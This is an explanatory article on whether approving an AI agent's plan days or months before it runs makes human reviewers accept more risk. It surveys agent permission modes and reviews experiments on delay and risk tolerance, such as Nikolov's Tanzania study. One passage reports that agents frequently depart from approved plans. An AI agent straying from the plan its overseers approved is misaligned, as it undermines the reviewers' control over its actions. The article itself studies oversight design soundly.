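# Does approving an AI agent's plan well before execution lead human overseers to accept more risk?

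## What does it mean to approve an agent's plan in advance?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools, such as sending messages, editing files or spending money. A person usually decides what the agent may do, often in advance by approving a written plan or setting a rule. The agent may then act minutes, days or months later. In experiments with money, people seem to take more risk when a gamble or its payout is further off, which gives some reason to think this delay matters, although a direct test of what people do when the moment arrives found the opposite. Nobody appears to have run the matching experiment on people who supervise agents, changing only the time between approval and execution, so any answer about them rests partly on inference from the gambling experiments.

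### Agents and their plans

Tools distinguish an agent from a chatbot. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. A tool here is an operation that another service makes available. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives the examples of reading an email, transferring funds and deleting a file. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool use that Anthropic counted, and most of what researchers know about plans and approvals comes from coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor.

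When a developer asks one of these products for a plan, the agent reads the relevant files, traces how the parts of the program depend on one another, and drafts a document listing which files it intends to change and how. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, who mostly received such plans as a single text file and refined it by chatting with the agent. In *AgentClick*, Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026) instead built an interface that shows each step as a separate card. In their demonstration, Claude Code planned the training of a small image-recognition model, with cards for setting up the software, writing the training program, running it, saving progress and evaluating the result. The user added two conditions, about how often to save and about keeping the processor busy, and the agent then carried out the amended plan.

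Even a careful reviewer (the person who decides whether the plan may go ahead) is approving something uncertain. A list of steps shows what the agent intends, but not which steps rest on guesses. One engineer told Felder and colleagues about a plan that depended on a connection the company's network did not allow, a restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Agents also stray from their plans. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which agents frequently departed from the prescribed plan.

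### Four ways to give permission

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one, a job engineers call a migration.

The company could ask for advance approval, where a reviewer reads the plan and permits it as a whole before the agent starts. Claude Code offers this as "plan mode". According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent can normally read and explore in that mode but cannot edit the source files until the user accepts the plan. Under per-action approval, the agent instead stops and asks just before each step, so somebody has to be awake to answer during a migration at night. Claude Code's Manual mode works roughly this way, with a prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

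A standing rule covers a whole class of actions. Yan tested rules for four classes, described in plain language: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Users marked each one "allow", "ask" or "never". Only "allow" and "never" settle the decision in advance. Under "ask", the person decides on each action when it comes up, which is per-action approval.

The last possibility is automated review, where a second AI model checks actions before they run and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous. Automated review has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans since August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). With this default, the person's only decision may be to leave the setting on.

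Products mix these arrangements. A Claude Code user who accepts a plan also chooses between automated review of the actions that follow and manual approval of each edit. Depending on that choice, accepting the plan can be nearly the user's last decision about it or little more than a first review. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks migrations of live systems by default, and after a block the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Someone who approved the migration days earlier might well have to decide again on the night it runs.

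### Three moments and two delays

Any approval involves a decision, when the reviewer says yes; an execution, when the agent acts; and an outcome, when somebody learns or receives the result. The execution delay is the time from the decision to the execution. The outcome delay is the time from the decision to the outcome, so it includes the execution delay. Temporal distance is how far in the future an event is for the person deciding, whether the gap is an execution delay or an outcome delay.

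If the reviewer approves the migration at ten on Monday morning, the agent runs it at eleven on Friday night, and the staff check the records at nine on Saturday morning, then the execution delay is about four and a half days and the outcome delay is nearly five. The outcome delay can also be much longer than the execution delay. If an agent deletes a set of old invoices seconds after the reviewer agrees, and the accountants don't notice until the end of the quarter, the execution delay is close to zero but the outcome delay is weeks. Experimenters have studied the two delays separately, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

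### How long the gap lasts in practice

In current plan modes, the agent starts work almost immediately after a person approves the plan. In Claude Code, for example, accepting a plan ends plan mode and the agent starts editing.

The work that follows approval is usually short too. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on Claude Code data from spring 2026, reports a median of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes, though its times include waiting for tests to finish. These figures include small requests, and work that follows an approved plan probably takes longer. In a preliminary experiment for *AgentTime* (2026),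 agents re-implemented entire programs. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average and Claude Opus 4.8 took 85, with a longest run of just under three hours.

Some runs last a day or more. Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents* describes agents that propose a plan, wait for approval and then work for hours or days. The company's *Share your experience with Long-running Agents* lists runs of 25 hours to rework a login and access system, 30 hours for a mobile app and 36 hours for a chat platform. Cursor chose these examples, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical run lasts. In a 36-hour run, a single approval covers both the first edit, made moments after the reviewer clicks "yes", and the last, made a day and a half later.

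The longest cases come from mathematics. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) left 1,000 agents to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents worked for 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them, although an automated classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. The first such proof had taken 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes that work as largely autonomous, but a researcher gave the agents direction during those 11 days.

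Published daily totals add up the hours of agents working in parallel, so they are easy to misread as the run time of a single agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026, while employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours in an average day.

The other is the "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines it as the length of task an agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. It therefore measures difficulty rather than how long the agent works. In February 2026, Anthropic contrasted METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with actual working stretches in Claude Code, where the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*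 (2026) also measures task size in human working time. It reports that by May 2026 about a quarter of the individual users sampled had given Codex at least one job that would take a person more than eight hours. The agent may finish such a job within a few hours of approval.

Schedules and rules can create gaps of days or months between approval and execution. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives the example of an instruction to take the top bug from the team's list every night at two, attempt a fix and submit a draft for review. According to Anthropic's documentation, users don't choose a permission mode when they create such a task in the cloud. The task runs by itself, though some runs may stop to wait for the user. For scheduled tasks on their own computers, users can configure the permission prompts. Someone who writes the nightly instruction on a Monday approves both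 that night's run and a run next month on a bug that nobody has reported yet.

Standing rules can approve actions even further in advance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets some commands run without asking. Anthropic doesn't report how old these rules are, but a rule saved in a settings file stays there until someone changes it, so months can easily pass between writing a rule and running a command under it. A review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents, cited by Yan, found that a permission set in advance may not fit the later situation.

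The Monday-to-Friday migration falls between these cases. Plan modes start work as soon as the plan is approved, so a four-day gap occurs only when someone approves a specific plan and schedules it for later. Companies already do this with risky changes to live systems, which they prefer to make when few customers are using them.

### The question, stated exactly

On Monday the agent submits its plan, and the reviewer has to decide whether the migration may go ahead on Friday night. There is an 88% chance that it works and the company gains 10 units (a unit could be a thousand dollars), and a 12% chance that it damages the customer records and the company loses 100. The average result is a loss of 3.2 units, so a reviewer who considered only the average would refuse. Real plans rarely come with such numbers, but the example includes them so that two reviewers who answer differently cannot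 simply be disagreeing about the odds.

Risk tolerance is how much uncertainty about the result a person accepts for a given expected gain. Delay has raised a reviewer's risk tolerance if the highest chance of harm they will accept goes up as execution moves further off, while the plan, the odds and everything the reviewer knows stay the same. For example, a reviewer might refuse a migration that is due to start in a minute but approve the same migration for Friday.

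A high approval rate doesn't show that reviewers are willing to accept more risk, because people approve plans for other reasons. A reviewer who clicks "yes" without reading has not accepted a 12% chance of disaster, because they never considered it. After forty clean migrations, a reviewer may trust the agent enough to believe the real chance of failure is 2%, and approve while being as cautious as before. Fatigue can also lead to approval, but it depends on how many requests the reviewer handled earlier in the day, not on when the agent will act.

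Figures from real products don't separate the effect of timing from these other differences. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of plans. This gap may have nothing to do with people being stricter in advance, because a plan is longer than a one-line command and users also choose "no" to ask for changes to it.

Reviewers can also have good reasons to agree more readily to a distant plan. If the approval is revocable, meaning that the reviewer can withdraw it before execution, saying yes on Monday commits the company to rather little, because someone may test the backup on Wednesday, find it broken and call the migration off. Nobody can withdraw a binding approval, so a reviewer who grants a revocable approval but refuses a binding one may be equally careful in both cases. The troubling case is a reviewer who says yes on Monday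 to odds they would turn down at eleven on Friday night, with nothing relevant learned in between. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency.

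## Does a longer wait between commitment and execution raise risk-taking?

Jones and Johnson (1973), in *Delay of Consequences and the Riskiness of Decisions*, proposed that the longer people have to wait for the consequences of a decision, the more they lean towards the risky option. Early tests gave mixed results, according to Shelley (1991) in *Gain/Loss Asymmetry in Risky Intertemporal Choice*. Those tests delayed the consequences, but a reviewer who on Monday approves a migration scheduled for Friday also waits for the agent to act. The closest evidence on this delay in execution comes from a field experiment in Tanzania, which Nikolov (2020) describes in *Time Delay and Investment Decisions*.

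### Two cups in Morogoro

Nikolov's team recruited 350 adults around Morogoro with the help of village and district leaders. Most worked in informal farming, and their average age was 36. Each person had 2,000 shillings, then worth about $1.30, to divide between a "savings" cup and a "business" cup. They got back whatever they put in the savings cup, plus either five times what they put in the business cup or nothing from it, depending on a coin flip.

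Someone who put 1,000 shillings in each cup would end up with either 6,000 shillings or 1,000, while someone who put everything in the business cup would end up with either 10,000 or nothing. Each shilling in the business cup returned 2.5 shillings on average.

The experiment had three stages. Participants first planned how to divide the money, knowing the date on which they would carry out the plan. On that date, the staff gave them the cash, they placed it in the cups as planned, and the staff took it away for safekeeping. At the last session, a coin toss determined what happened to the money in the business cup, and everyone collected their money from both cups.

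The five groups of 70 people differed only in when they carried out their plans. One group did so on the day of the decision, and the others one, two, three or four weeks later. All five were due their payout four weeks after the decision.

The plans were binding, and the staff said so at the start and again when they handed over the cash, so nobody could choose a risky plan in the hope of backing out later.

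Standard economic theory predicts no difference between the groups. Both cups paid out on the same day regardless of group, so the date the money went in should not affect how people divided it.

### Bolder plans at longer delays

The share of their money that people put in the business cup rose with every extra week before execution. Across the whole sample, it was 67%.

| Execution delay | Extra stake compared with no delay (shillings) | Same, with controls | Average stake |
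|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1,173 (59%) |
| 1 week | 128 | 110 | 1,301 (65%) |
| 2 weeks | 171 | 148 | 1,344 (67%) |
| 3 weeks | 215 | 184 | 1,387 (69%) |
| 4 weeks | 268 | 226 | 1,441 (72%) |

The averages in the last column are calculated from the differences without controls and the overall mean of 1,329 shillings. The controls adjust for age, sex, marital status, number of children, assets, a score on a pattern-recognition test, and earlier answers to questions about risk and patience. All differences are statistically significant at the 1% level, with or without controls.

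Nikolov summarises the effect as 57 shillings a week, or about 3% of the endowment, which adds up to about 11% after four weeks. Those figures match the estimates with controls. Without controls, the four-week difference is 13.4% of the endowment.

The one-week group staked 128 shillings more than the no-delay group, nearly half of the four-week effect. Each further week added only about 40 to 50 shillings. People may treat "today" differently from "later", with the exact length of the delay mattering less. But the effect may also have grown by the same amount every week, which would have made the one-week difference 67 shillings. The one-week estimate has a standard error of 45 shillings, so it is too imprecise to rule this out.

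How the effect grows with delay matters for agents because few approvals precede execution by weeks. If it grows steadily, the effect of the four and a half days between Monday's approval and Friday's migration would be less than 2% of the endowment. If most of it appears as soon as execution is no longer immediate, it could be around 6%. Both numbers are guesses because Nikolov did not test delays of hours or a few days.

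The effect did not differ significantly by sex, schooling, earnings or test score, but the schooling estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real difference. The four-week delay raised stakes by about 248 shillings among less-schooled people and by only about 32 among those with more schooling. Fewer than twenty of the people in the no-delay and four-week groups had that much schooling, so the gap may be chance. The reviewers who approve software agents' plans are mostly well educated, and the experiment provides very little evidence about people like them.

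### The wait after execution

The payout date was fixed, so everyone waited four weeks for the outcome. A longer wait for the outcome therefore can't explain any extra risk the four-week group took.

The design also creates a problem, because each week added before execution shortened the wait between execution and the coin flip by a week. People in the no-delay group put their money in the cups on the first day and then waited four weeks for the flip, while people in the four-week group put theirs in at about the time of the flip. The four-week group may have staked more because execution was far away, or because they would spend less time waiting with the money already in the cup. Both explanations predict the same pattern, and the experiment has no group that would separate them.

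Waiting for a result may make people take less risk. In *Investment, Resolution of Risk, and the Role of Affect* (van Winden, Krawczyk and Hopfensitz, 2010), students in Amsterdam decided how much of 20 euros of their own money to invest. Those who had to wait two days for the result invested about 2.8 euros less than those who learned it at once, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The students' wait began when they made the decision, so the parallel with Morogoro is loose.

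The same ambiguity could arise with the migration. Suppose the staff will check the customer records on Saturday morning, whenever the migration runs. A reviewer might prefer a Friday night run to a Monday night run because a Monday run would leave the company using unchecked records all week. That preference would be sensible and would have nothing to do with Friday feeling distant.

An experimenter can't lengthen the execution delay alone, because the execution delay and the wait after it add up to the outcome delay. If Nikolov had kept the wait after execution constant, the payout would have come later instead.

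Nikolov also describes the result as evidence of time inconsistency (another name for dynamic inconsistency), which is a stronger claim than the design supports. The participants in Morogoro planned once and could not change their minds, and the comparison is between different people. The no-delay group also doesn't show what the four-week group would have chosen on its execution day, because nobody in the experiment divided the money just before the coin flip. The no-delay group chose four weeks before learning the result, while the four-week group was about to learn it on its execution day.

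### How much weight the result can bear

The stakes were small. The endowment was a little over 1% of average monthly earnings, which were about 157,000 shillings. Participants also risked none of their own money, so at worst they went home without a windfall.

More important for the question about reviewers, the bet was very favourable. Moving an extra 268 shillings to the business cup raised a person's expected payout by about 400. Someone who cared only about the average result would have put in everything, so the longer delay brought people closer to that choice. The migration in the running example, by contrast, loses 3.2 units on average. A longer delay may well lead people to put more into a favourable bet without making them any readier to accept an unfavourable one, and Nikolov did not test unfavourable bets.

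The groups also differed in education. The share of people with more than primary schooling was 39% in the one-week group and between 10% and 19% in the others. Nikolov reports that this difference is not statistically significant, with p-values of 0.23 and 0.19 on two tests. But Nikolov (2019) states in the trial's registration, *Is Risk Tolerance Time Inconsistent?*, that a computer assigned each person individually. A chi-squared test that assumes individual assignment gives a p-value below 0.001. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large, so the assignment may not have gone exactly as described.

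The imbalance in schooling probably explains little of the result. The share of better-schooled people was almost the same in the no-delay group (13%) and the four-week group (11%), so schooling can't explain the difference between those two groups, which was the largest. It could have inflated the increase at one week, since schooling is not among the controls. But better-schooled people in the no-delay group staked only about 61 shillings more than others. As a rough estimate, the imbalance would therefore explain about 16 shillings of the 128-shilling increase.

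Two other concerns, initial differences between the groups and dropouts, are minor. When asked earlier how much of 1,800 shillings they would put into a similar gamble, the four-week group chose 1,160 and the no-delay group 1,244, so the group that later made the boldest plans started out slightly more cautious. Fifteen participants dropped out, but they had already made their plans, and the main analysis includes all 350 people.

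A more serious limitation is that the evidence comes from one experiment, which nobody else seems to have repeated. Nikolov registered the trial in July 2019, three years after the fieldwork ended and a year after publishing the results in *Economics Bulletin*, so readers can't use the registration to check that the measures were chosen before the data were seen. The registration also lists no public data. In IDEAS, an index of economics research, every named paper that cites the experiment is one of Nikolov's own.

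### The reference-point model

Nikolov starts from the idea that people judge a result against a reference point, an amount that feels neutral. Anything above it is a gain and anything below it is a loss. Losses count more than gains of the same size, by a factor γ (gamma) of typically about 2. People also value money less the later they receive it. If δ (delta) is the weekly discount factor, a shilling due in t weeks is worth δ^t shillings today.

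The endowment is 1, the time until execution is t1 and the time until payout is t2. Nikolov assumes that the reference point is the present value of the endowment, discounted from the day it arrives, which is δ^t1. The longer people have to wait for the endowment, the lower this reference point is and the less it hurts to lose the money.

Now suppose that the business cup pays k times the stake. If the business succeeds, the payout is worth kδ^t2 today, which is a gain of kδ^t2 − δ^t1. If it fails, the person has lost the whole reference amount, and this counts as γδ^t1. At even odds, the person invests when

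½(kδ^t2 − δ^t1) − ½γδ^t1 > 0,

which rearranges to

k > (1 + γ)δ^t1 / δ^t2.

A longer execution delay makes δ^t1 smaller, which lowers the multiple that the business cup has to pay. Suppose γ = 2 and the weekly δ is 0.97. This is steep discounting, since a shilling due in a year would be worth only about a fifth of a shilling today. With payout at four weeks, the required multiple falls from 3.39 with no execution delay to 3.00 with a four-week delay. The result in Morogoro went in the same direction.

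The size of the effect does not fit this account. The real cup paid five times the stake, far more than either threshold, so this person would invest everything at any delay. The delay changes the decision only for people whose γ lies between about 3.4 and 4, because less loss-averse people always invest and more loss-averse people never do. With milder discounting, the range is even narrower.

In this model, people put in everything or nothing. To match the averages in the table, 59% of the no-delay group and 72% of the four-week group would have had to put in everything. About 41% of people would then need a γ above 3.4, and 13% would need a γ in the narrow band where delay makes a difference. Neither is plausible if a typical γ is about 2.

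Most participants seem to have split their money rather than investing all or none of it. Van Winden and colleagues explain why models of this kind predict extreme choices: when value rises in nearly a straight line, the next shilling is about as attractive as the last, so a person who wants to invest one wants to invest them all. With an average investment of 1,329 shillings, all-or-nothing choices would have a standard deviation of about 940. The actual figure was about 270, judging by the differences between the groups and the 11% of the variation that they explain.

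A more serious problem is that the savings cup paid no interest, while the model assumes that saved money keeps its present value, as if it earned just enough interest to make up for the wait. For someone in the no-delay group, saving meant handing over 2,000 shillings on the first day and getting the same 2,000 back four weeks later, which is a loss in the model's terms.

Counting that loss changes the condition for investing to

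k > 2γ − (γ − 1)δ^t1 / δ^t2.

With the same values as before, the required multiple is 2.87 with no execution delay and 3.00 with a four-week delay. The multiple now rises with the delay, so the model predicts slightly less risk-taking when execution is further off, the opposite of what Nikolov found. The explanation works only if participants did not mind leaving their savings in the cup for weeks without interest, even though they valued money less the later they received it. Nikolov acknowledges that the experiment can't rule out other explanations.

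## Do people take more risk when the outcome is further off?

Most researchers studying time and risk have delayed the result of a gamble. Participants choose between two lotteries today, and the draw and payment follow either the same day or weeks or months later. In Morogoro, Nikolov instead kept the payout date fixed and varied the day on which participants put money into the cups.

When the outcome is delayed, participants have no cash to hand over after choosing and only have to wait for the draw. The wait also postpones the prize, which may make it feel smaller, and people tend to be less cautious about small amounts. An experimenter has to check that this isn't the whole explanation for any extra risk participants take.

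The Friday migration involves both delays, so experiments on outcome delay are relevant to it. But if a reviewer did accept more risk for Friday, these experiments couldn't show which delay was responsible.

### Ten choices, made twice

In *Risk aversion in the present and the future*, Noussair and Wu (2006) gave 44 undergraduates at Emory University ten choices between a safe lottery and a risky one. The safe lottery paid $10 or $8, and the risky one paid $19.25 or $0.50. In each choice, both lotteries had the same chance of paying the higher amount, which rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last.

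Most people choose the safe lottery in the early rows and switch to the risky one further down, so the number of safe choices measures how cautious they are. Someone who cared only about the average payout would choose the safe lottery four times. At a 40% chance of the higher amount, the safe lottery pays $8.80 on average and the risky one $8.00. At 50%, the safe lottery pays $9.00 on average and the risky one $9.88.

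Each student filled in the sheet twice. For the first sheet, they rolled a die at the end of the session and took home the money. For the second, they came back three months later to roll and collect their winnings. One roll picked the row that counted and another decided the payout. Students completed both sheets before rolling for the first, so luck on the first could not affect their choices on the second.

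With the later lottery, 17 of the 44 students made fewer safe choices, 4 made more, and 23 made the same number. If delay made no difference, a split as uneven as 17 to 4 would occur less than 1% of the time. Noussair and Wu estimate that between 24% and 53% of the population they sampled would be more risk tolerant for the later lottery.

The shifts were small. In the individual results, 13 of the 17 students moved by a single row, meaning they accepted the risky lottery at a chance of winning 10 percentage points lower than before. The average number of safe choices fell from 5.43 to 5.20, equivalent to a drop of a little over 2 percentage points in that chance. One student moved six rows in the opposite direction, and without that student the average change would be nearly 4 points.

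Some of the 23 students who did not change may have shifted by less than the sheet could detect. A student who needs a 58% chance to accept the risky lottery today, but only 52% in three months, would fill in both sheets identically. Noussair and Wu therefore consider their 39% figure conservative.

Of the 17 students, 14 still chose the safe lottery at least four times on the second sheet, so their choices had moved towards a higher average payout. Only three chose it fewer than four times, which meant taking the risky lottery at odds where the safe one paid more on average. A reviewer who approves the migration, a losing bet on average, is more like those three.

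Everyone filled in the sheet for the immediate lottery first, which is a weakness. Noussair and Wu cite earlier work in which people became more cautious on a second sheet, so the order should have hidden the effect rather than produced it, but they did not reverse the order to check. The students also saw both dates and could have guessed the experiment's purpose.

### The small follow-ups

Noussair and Wu ran two further tests with 19 other students. In one, the first lottery was a day away and the second was two months and a day away. This tested whether people treat "today" as a special case, and any doubt about being paid later applied to both lotteries. In the other, ten of the 19 compared an immediate lottery with one two months away that paid twice as much. If the later lottery had seemed less risky only because its prizes felt smaller, doubling them should have removed the effect.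 A person would have to discount the future at more than 6,300% a year for the doubled prizes to feel smaller than the immediate ones.

| Comparison | Students | More risk tolerant later | Less | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now and in three months | 44 | 17 | 4 | 23 |
| In one day and in two months and a day | 19 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| Now and in two months, later prizes doubled | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
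| Now and in two months and a day, same prizes | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Noussair and Wu present the conclusions from both tests as conjectures. The first test covered only one pair of future dates, and its result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). In the second, they did not measure how steeply the ten students discounted money.

The last row of the table reports a near-repeat of the main experiment with the same ten students and a slightly shorter delay. It found no shift in either direction. Ten people are too few for this to count as a failed replication, or for the doubled-prize test to settle much.

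### Long shots in Trento

In *Time-Dependent Gambling* (2002), Sagristano, Trope and Liberman asked people to rate 20 gambles and say how much they would bid to play each one. Some participants imagined playing soon and others in the more distant future, and no real money was at stake. According to Savadori and Mittone, in *Temporal Distance Reduces the Attractiveness of P-bets Compared to $-bets* (2015), gambles with a small chance of a large prize became more attractive with the longer delay, and those with a good chance of a small prize became less so.

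Savadori and Mittone tested the same idea with real money at the University of Trento. Students chose between a 60% chance of €14 and a 2% chance of €400. Unlike the students in Atlanta, each student saw only one date, so they couldn't compare their choice for today with their choice for later.

In the first experiment, 9 of the 42 students who would play that day chose the long shot, compared with 18 of the 42 who would play a month later. The difference is 21 percentage points, but with groups this small the true difference could plausibly be from about 2 to 41 points.

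The second experiment had 200 students in four groups of 50. Of those playing the same day, 24% chose the long shot, compared with 30% at two weeks, 46% at three months and 56% at six months. The increase over same-day play was significant at three and six months but not at two weeks. Savadori and Mittone had expected the effect to fade at six months because a draw that distant would be hard to imagine, but it was largest then.

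In Trento, the long shot paid €8.00 on average and the likelier prize €8.40, so the delay moved people towards the option with the slightly lower average payout. This did not happen in Morogoro or in most of the Atlanta shifts. But the difference in Trento was only 40 cents, and nobody could lose money. The migration is nearly the reverse of a long shot, because it combines a likely small gain with an unlikely large loss.

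Savadori and Mittone's result may also overstate the effect of delay. They first tried out several pairs of lotteries, then used a pair very similar to the one that had shown the strongest effect. Choosing materials this way usually produces a larger effect than an average pair would.

Two further experiments used imaginary money, so participants had nothing to gain or lose. In one, 107 people answered questions about their feelings before choosing, and the delay made no significant difference to their choice. The other had 629 participants, a large sample for this literature, who imagined playing either immediately or in six months. The odds of choosing the more likely prize were about 1.9 to 2.5 times as high for the immediate game, depending on how the choice was displayed.

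### Lotteries against sure amounts

A finer way to measure risk tolerance is to find the sure amount that a person considers as good as a lottery, called its certainty equivalent. If someone would swap a 50% chance of $100 for $40 but not for $35, their certainty equivalent is between $35 and $40. A higher certainty equivalent means more risk tolerance.

Abdellaoui, Diecidue and Öncüler (2011), in *Risk Preferences at Different Time Periods*, compared the same people's choices between a sure amount and a lottery, with both either immediate or delayed. The sure amount always arrived on the same date as the lottery's prize, so impatience could not favour either. People were more risk tolerant when both were delayed. Epper and Fehr-Duda (2023), in *Risk in Time*, a review and model of how risk and delay interact, report that most participants gave the better outcome more weight when it was delayed.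 By contrast, slightly more than half of the students in the Atlanta study did not change, but its ten coarse rows of choices would miss many small shifts.

Studies of how people discount future money also suggest that people take more risk when the outcome is further off. Epper and Fehr-Duda cite Baucells and Heukamp (2010), among others, for the finding that people discount risky payoffs less steeply than sure ones. If a three-month wait reduces the value of a sure $40 more than the value of a lottery, then delaying both makes the lottery relatively more attractive.

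The effect of delay on risk taking depends on the date of the safe alternative. Idzikowska, Tyszka and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Delay on Risk Tolerance and Probability Weights*, recruited 57 students in Warsaw and excluded five for inconsistent answers. The students chose between sure amounts and a chance of winning 3,000 złoty, about $800, at five odds and with delays of zero, three and twelve months. One randomly chosen student received real money for one of their decisions. When the sure amount and the lottery had the same date, people were more risk tolerant at the longer delays. In a second experiment, the sure amount was available immediately, and delaying the lottery made people less willing to take the risk.

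For the migration, the effect of delay could depend on when the company would benefit from a refusal. If refusing leaves the old database running on Friday night, the safe and risky outcomes come at the same time, as in the first Warsaw experiment. If the supplier of the new database instead offers an immediate refund to customers who cancel, a reviewer deciding on Monday would weigh certain money that day against an uncertain gain later in the week. A longer wait for that gain could make the reviewer more cautious.

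### How consistent the results are

Epper and Fehr-Duda list seven experiments, published between 1973 and 2011, in which risk tolerance rose with delay, including those by Noussair and Wu, Sagristano and colleagues, and Abdellaoui and colleagues. The Trento and Warsaw results would extend the list. The finding is more credible because it holds across different countries and methods, and a flaw in one design is unlikely to affect all the others.

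The list leaves out at least one contrary result. Savadori and Mittone report that Nisan and Minkowich (1973) found people preferred larger, less likely prizes when they expected the result at once, and smaller, likelier ones when they expected it a week later. Most of the experiments are also small, and journals are more likely to publish a small experiment that finds an effect than one that doesn't, so the average published effect is probably too large.

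The results are hard to combine into one estimate of the effect's size. In Atlanta, a three-month delay lowered the chance of winning that people required by only a few percentage points. In Trento, a six-month delay raised the share choosing the long shot by 32 percentage points, but on a pair of lotteries likely to show a strong effect. Even there, if no students switched in the other direction, about two-thirds would have made the same choice at either date. Both experiments suggest that a substantial minority of people respond to a delay of months.

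There appears to be no meta-analysis of outcome delay and risk-taking, and no large preregistered replication of any of these experiments. *Risking the future?* (Kemel and Paraschiv, 2023), the most relevant recent paper, reports an experiment designed to control for both discounting and the moment when people learn the result. Participants were still more risk tolerant when the consequences came later. This makes it less likely that the earlier results came only from delayed prizes feeling smaller or from people enjoying the suspense.

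Recent replications have found much less support for the theory behind the study by Sagristano and colleagues. Construal-level theory holds that people think about distant events more abstractly than about near ones. Calderon and colleagues tested it with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions (*Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*, 2026). Among the 2,941 who took part in a repeat of an original experiment on distance in time, the near and distant groups differed by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original. Supporters of the theory have replied, in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, that considerable other evidence supports it, including recent large preregistered studies.

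SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a summary of a conference talk, reports that a separate project repeated 20 randomly selected studies of the theory with 6,513 participants, and 19 failed to replicate. Trautmann's *Distance from a distance* (2019) studied gambles and a kind of distance other than time. In one experiment, 174 students chose between a 15% chance of €180 and a 45% chance of €60, either for themselves or as advice to an acquaintance in a distant town. The 15% chance was chosen by 28% of those deciding for themselves and 25% of those giving advice, so distance did not make the riskier gamble more popular.

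These failed replications concern abstract thinking or distance in space and between people. None of them tested whether delaying a lottery changes how much risk people take, so they don't overturn the results from Atlanta or Trento. They do weaken the evidence from Sagristano and colleagues, because that experiment used imaginary money and came from a line of research with a poor replication record.

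### Months and days

The evidence that people take more risk when the outcome is further off comes mainly from delays of a month or more, while the migration is less than a week away. There is little evidence on short delays, and it does not suggest that people take more risk.

When a lottery was one day away instead of immediate, two of Noussair and Wu's ten students were more risk tolerant, two were less so and six did not change. Van Winden and colleagues' students invested somewhat less when they had to wait two days for the result, and Nisan and Minkowich's participants became more cautious with a one-week delay. In Trento, the two-week group chose the long shot only slightly more often than the same-day group, and the data are compatible with anything from an 11-point fall to a 23-point rise.

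These experiments differ in too many ways to show that people are cautious when the wait is short and take more risk when it is long. But nobody has shown that people tolerate more risk when the outcome is only a few days away, as it is for a reviewer who approves a plan on Monday for Friday. The evidence applies more directly to a standing rule that someone writes in January and an agent first uses in April, although the person writing the rule usually isn't given any odds.

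## Why would distance in time make a risk more acceptable?

Besides Nikolov's reference-point model, there are three main explanations for why people accept more risk when it is further in the future. Near risks may frighten people more. People may picture distant plans in less detail and so judge them mostly by their purpose. Or people may doubt that a distant event will happen, which may change how they treat the odds. Not all three explanations predict that a reviewer who approves Friday's migration on Monday will accept more risk.

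### Near risks feel worse

Someone who signs up for a parachute jump weeks ahead may look forward to it and then refuse to leave the plane, although the odds of an accident have not changed. Eisenbach and Schmalz (2013), in *Anxiety in the Face of Risk*, use this example to introduce a model of people who are more averse to imminent risks than to distant ones.

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered assessment of it. Fear grows as the risk gets closer, but the assessment doesn't depend on how soon the risk will arrive, and when the two conflict, people often act on their fear. For example, Jones and Johnson ran a simulated drug trial in 1973 in which volunteers chose their own dose, knowing that a larger one paid more but was more likely to cause unpleasant side effects. Volunteers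 chose higher doses for the next day than for immediate use, and those deciding about an immediate dose were also under more stress.

Eisenbach and Schmalz find the emotional explanation plausible, but their model does not depend on it. They describe only how people choose. In the model, a person has two utility functions, which convert an amount of money into how much the person values it. One, v, applies to money received now, and the other, u, to money received later. The function v is the more risk-averse of the two. A plan that covers today and one later period is worth

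E[v(c₀) + δu(c₁)],

where c₀ and c₁ are what the person receives in each period, δ is a discount factor, and E is the average over everything that could happen. When the later period arrives, the person judges c₁ again, this time with v. Impatience can't cause this switch, because δ multiplies the risky option and the safe one alike and so cancels out of the choice between them.

Suppose the reviewer values a result of x units at −e^(−ax), a common textbook formula in which a larger a means more risk aversion. Let a be 0.005 for distant risks and 0.02 for imminent ones (both numbers are invented). If the migration gains 10 units when it succeeds and loses 100 when it fails, then on Monday the reviewer would accept a chance of failure of up to 7.0%, but on Friday night only up to 2.8%.

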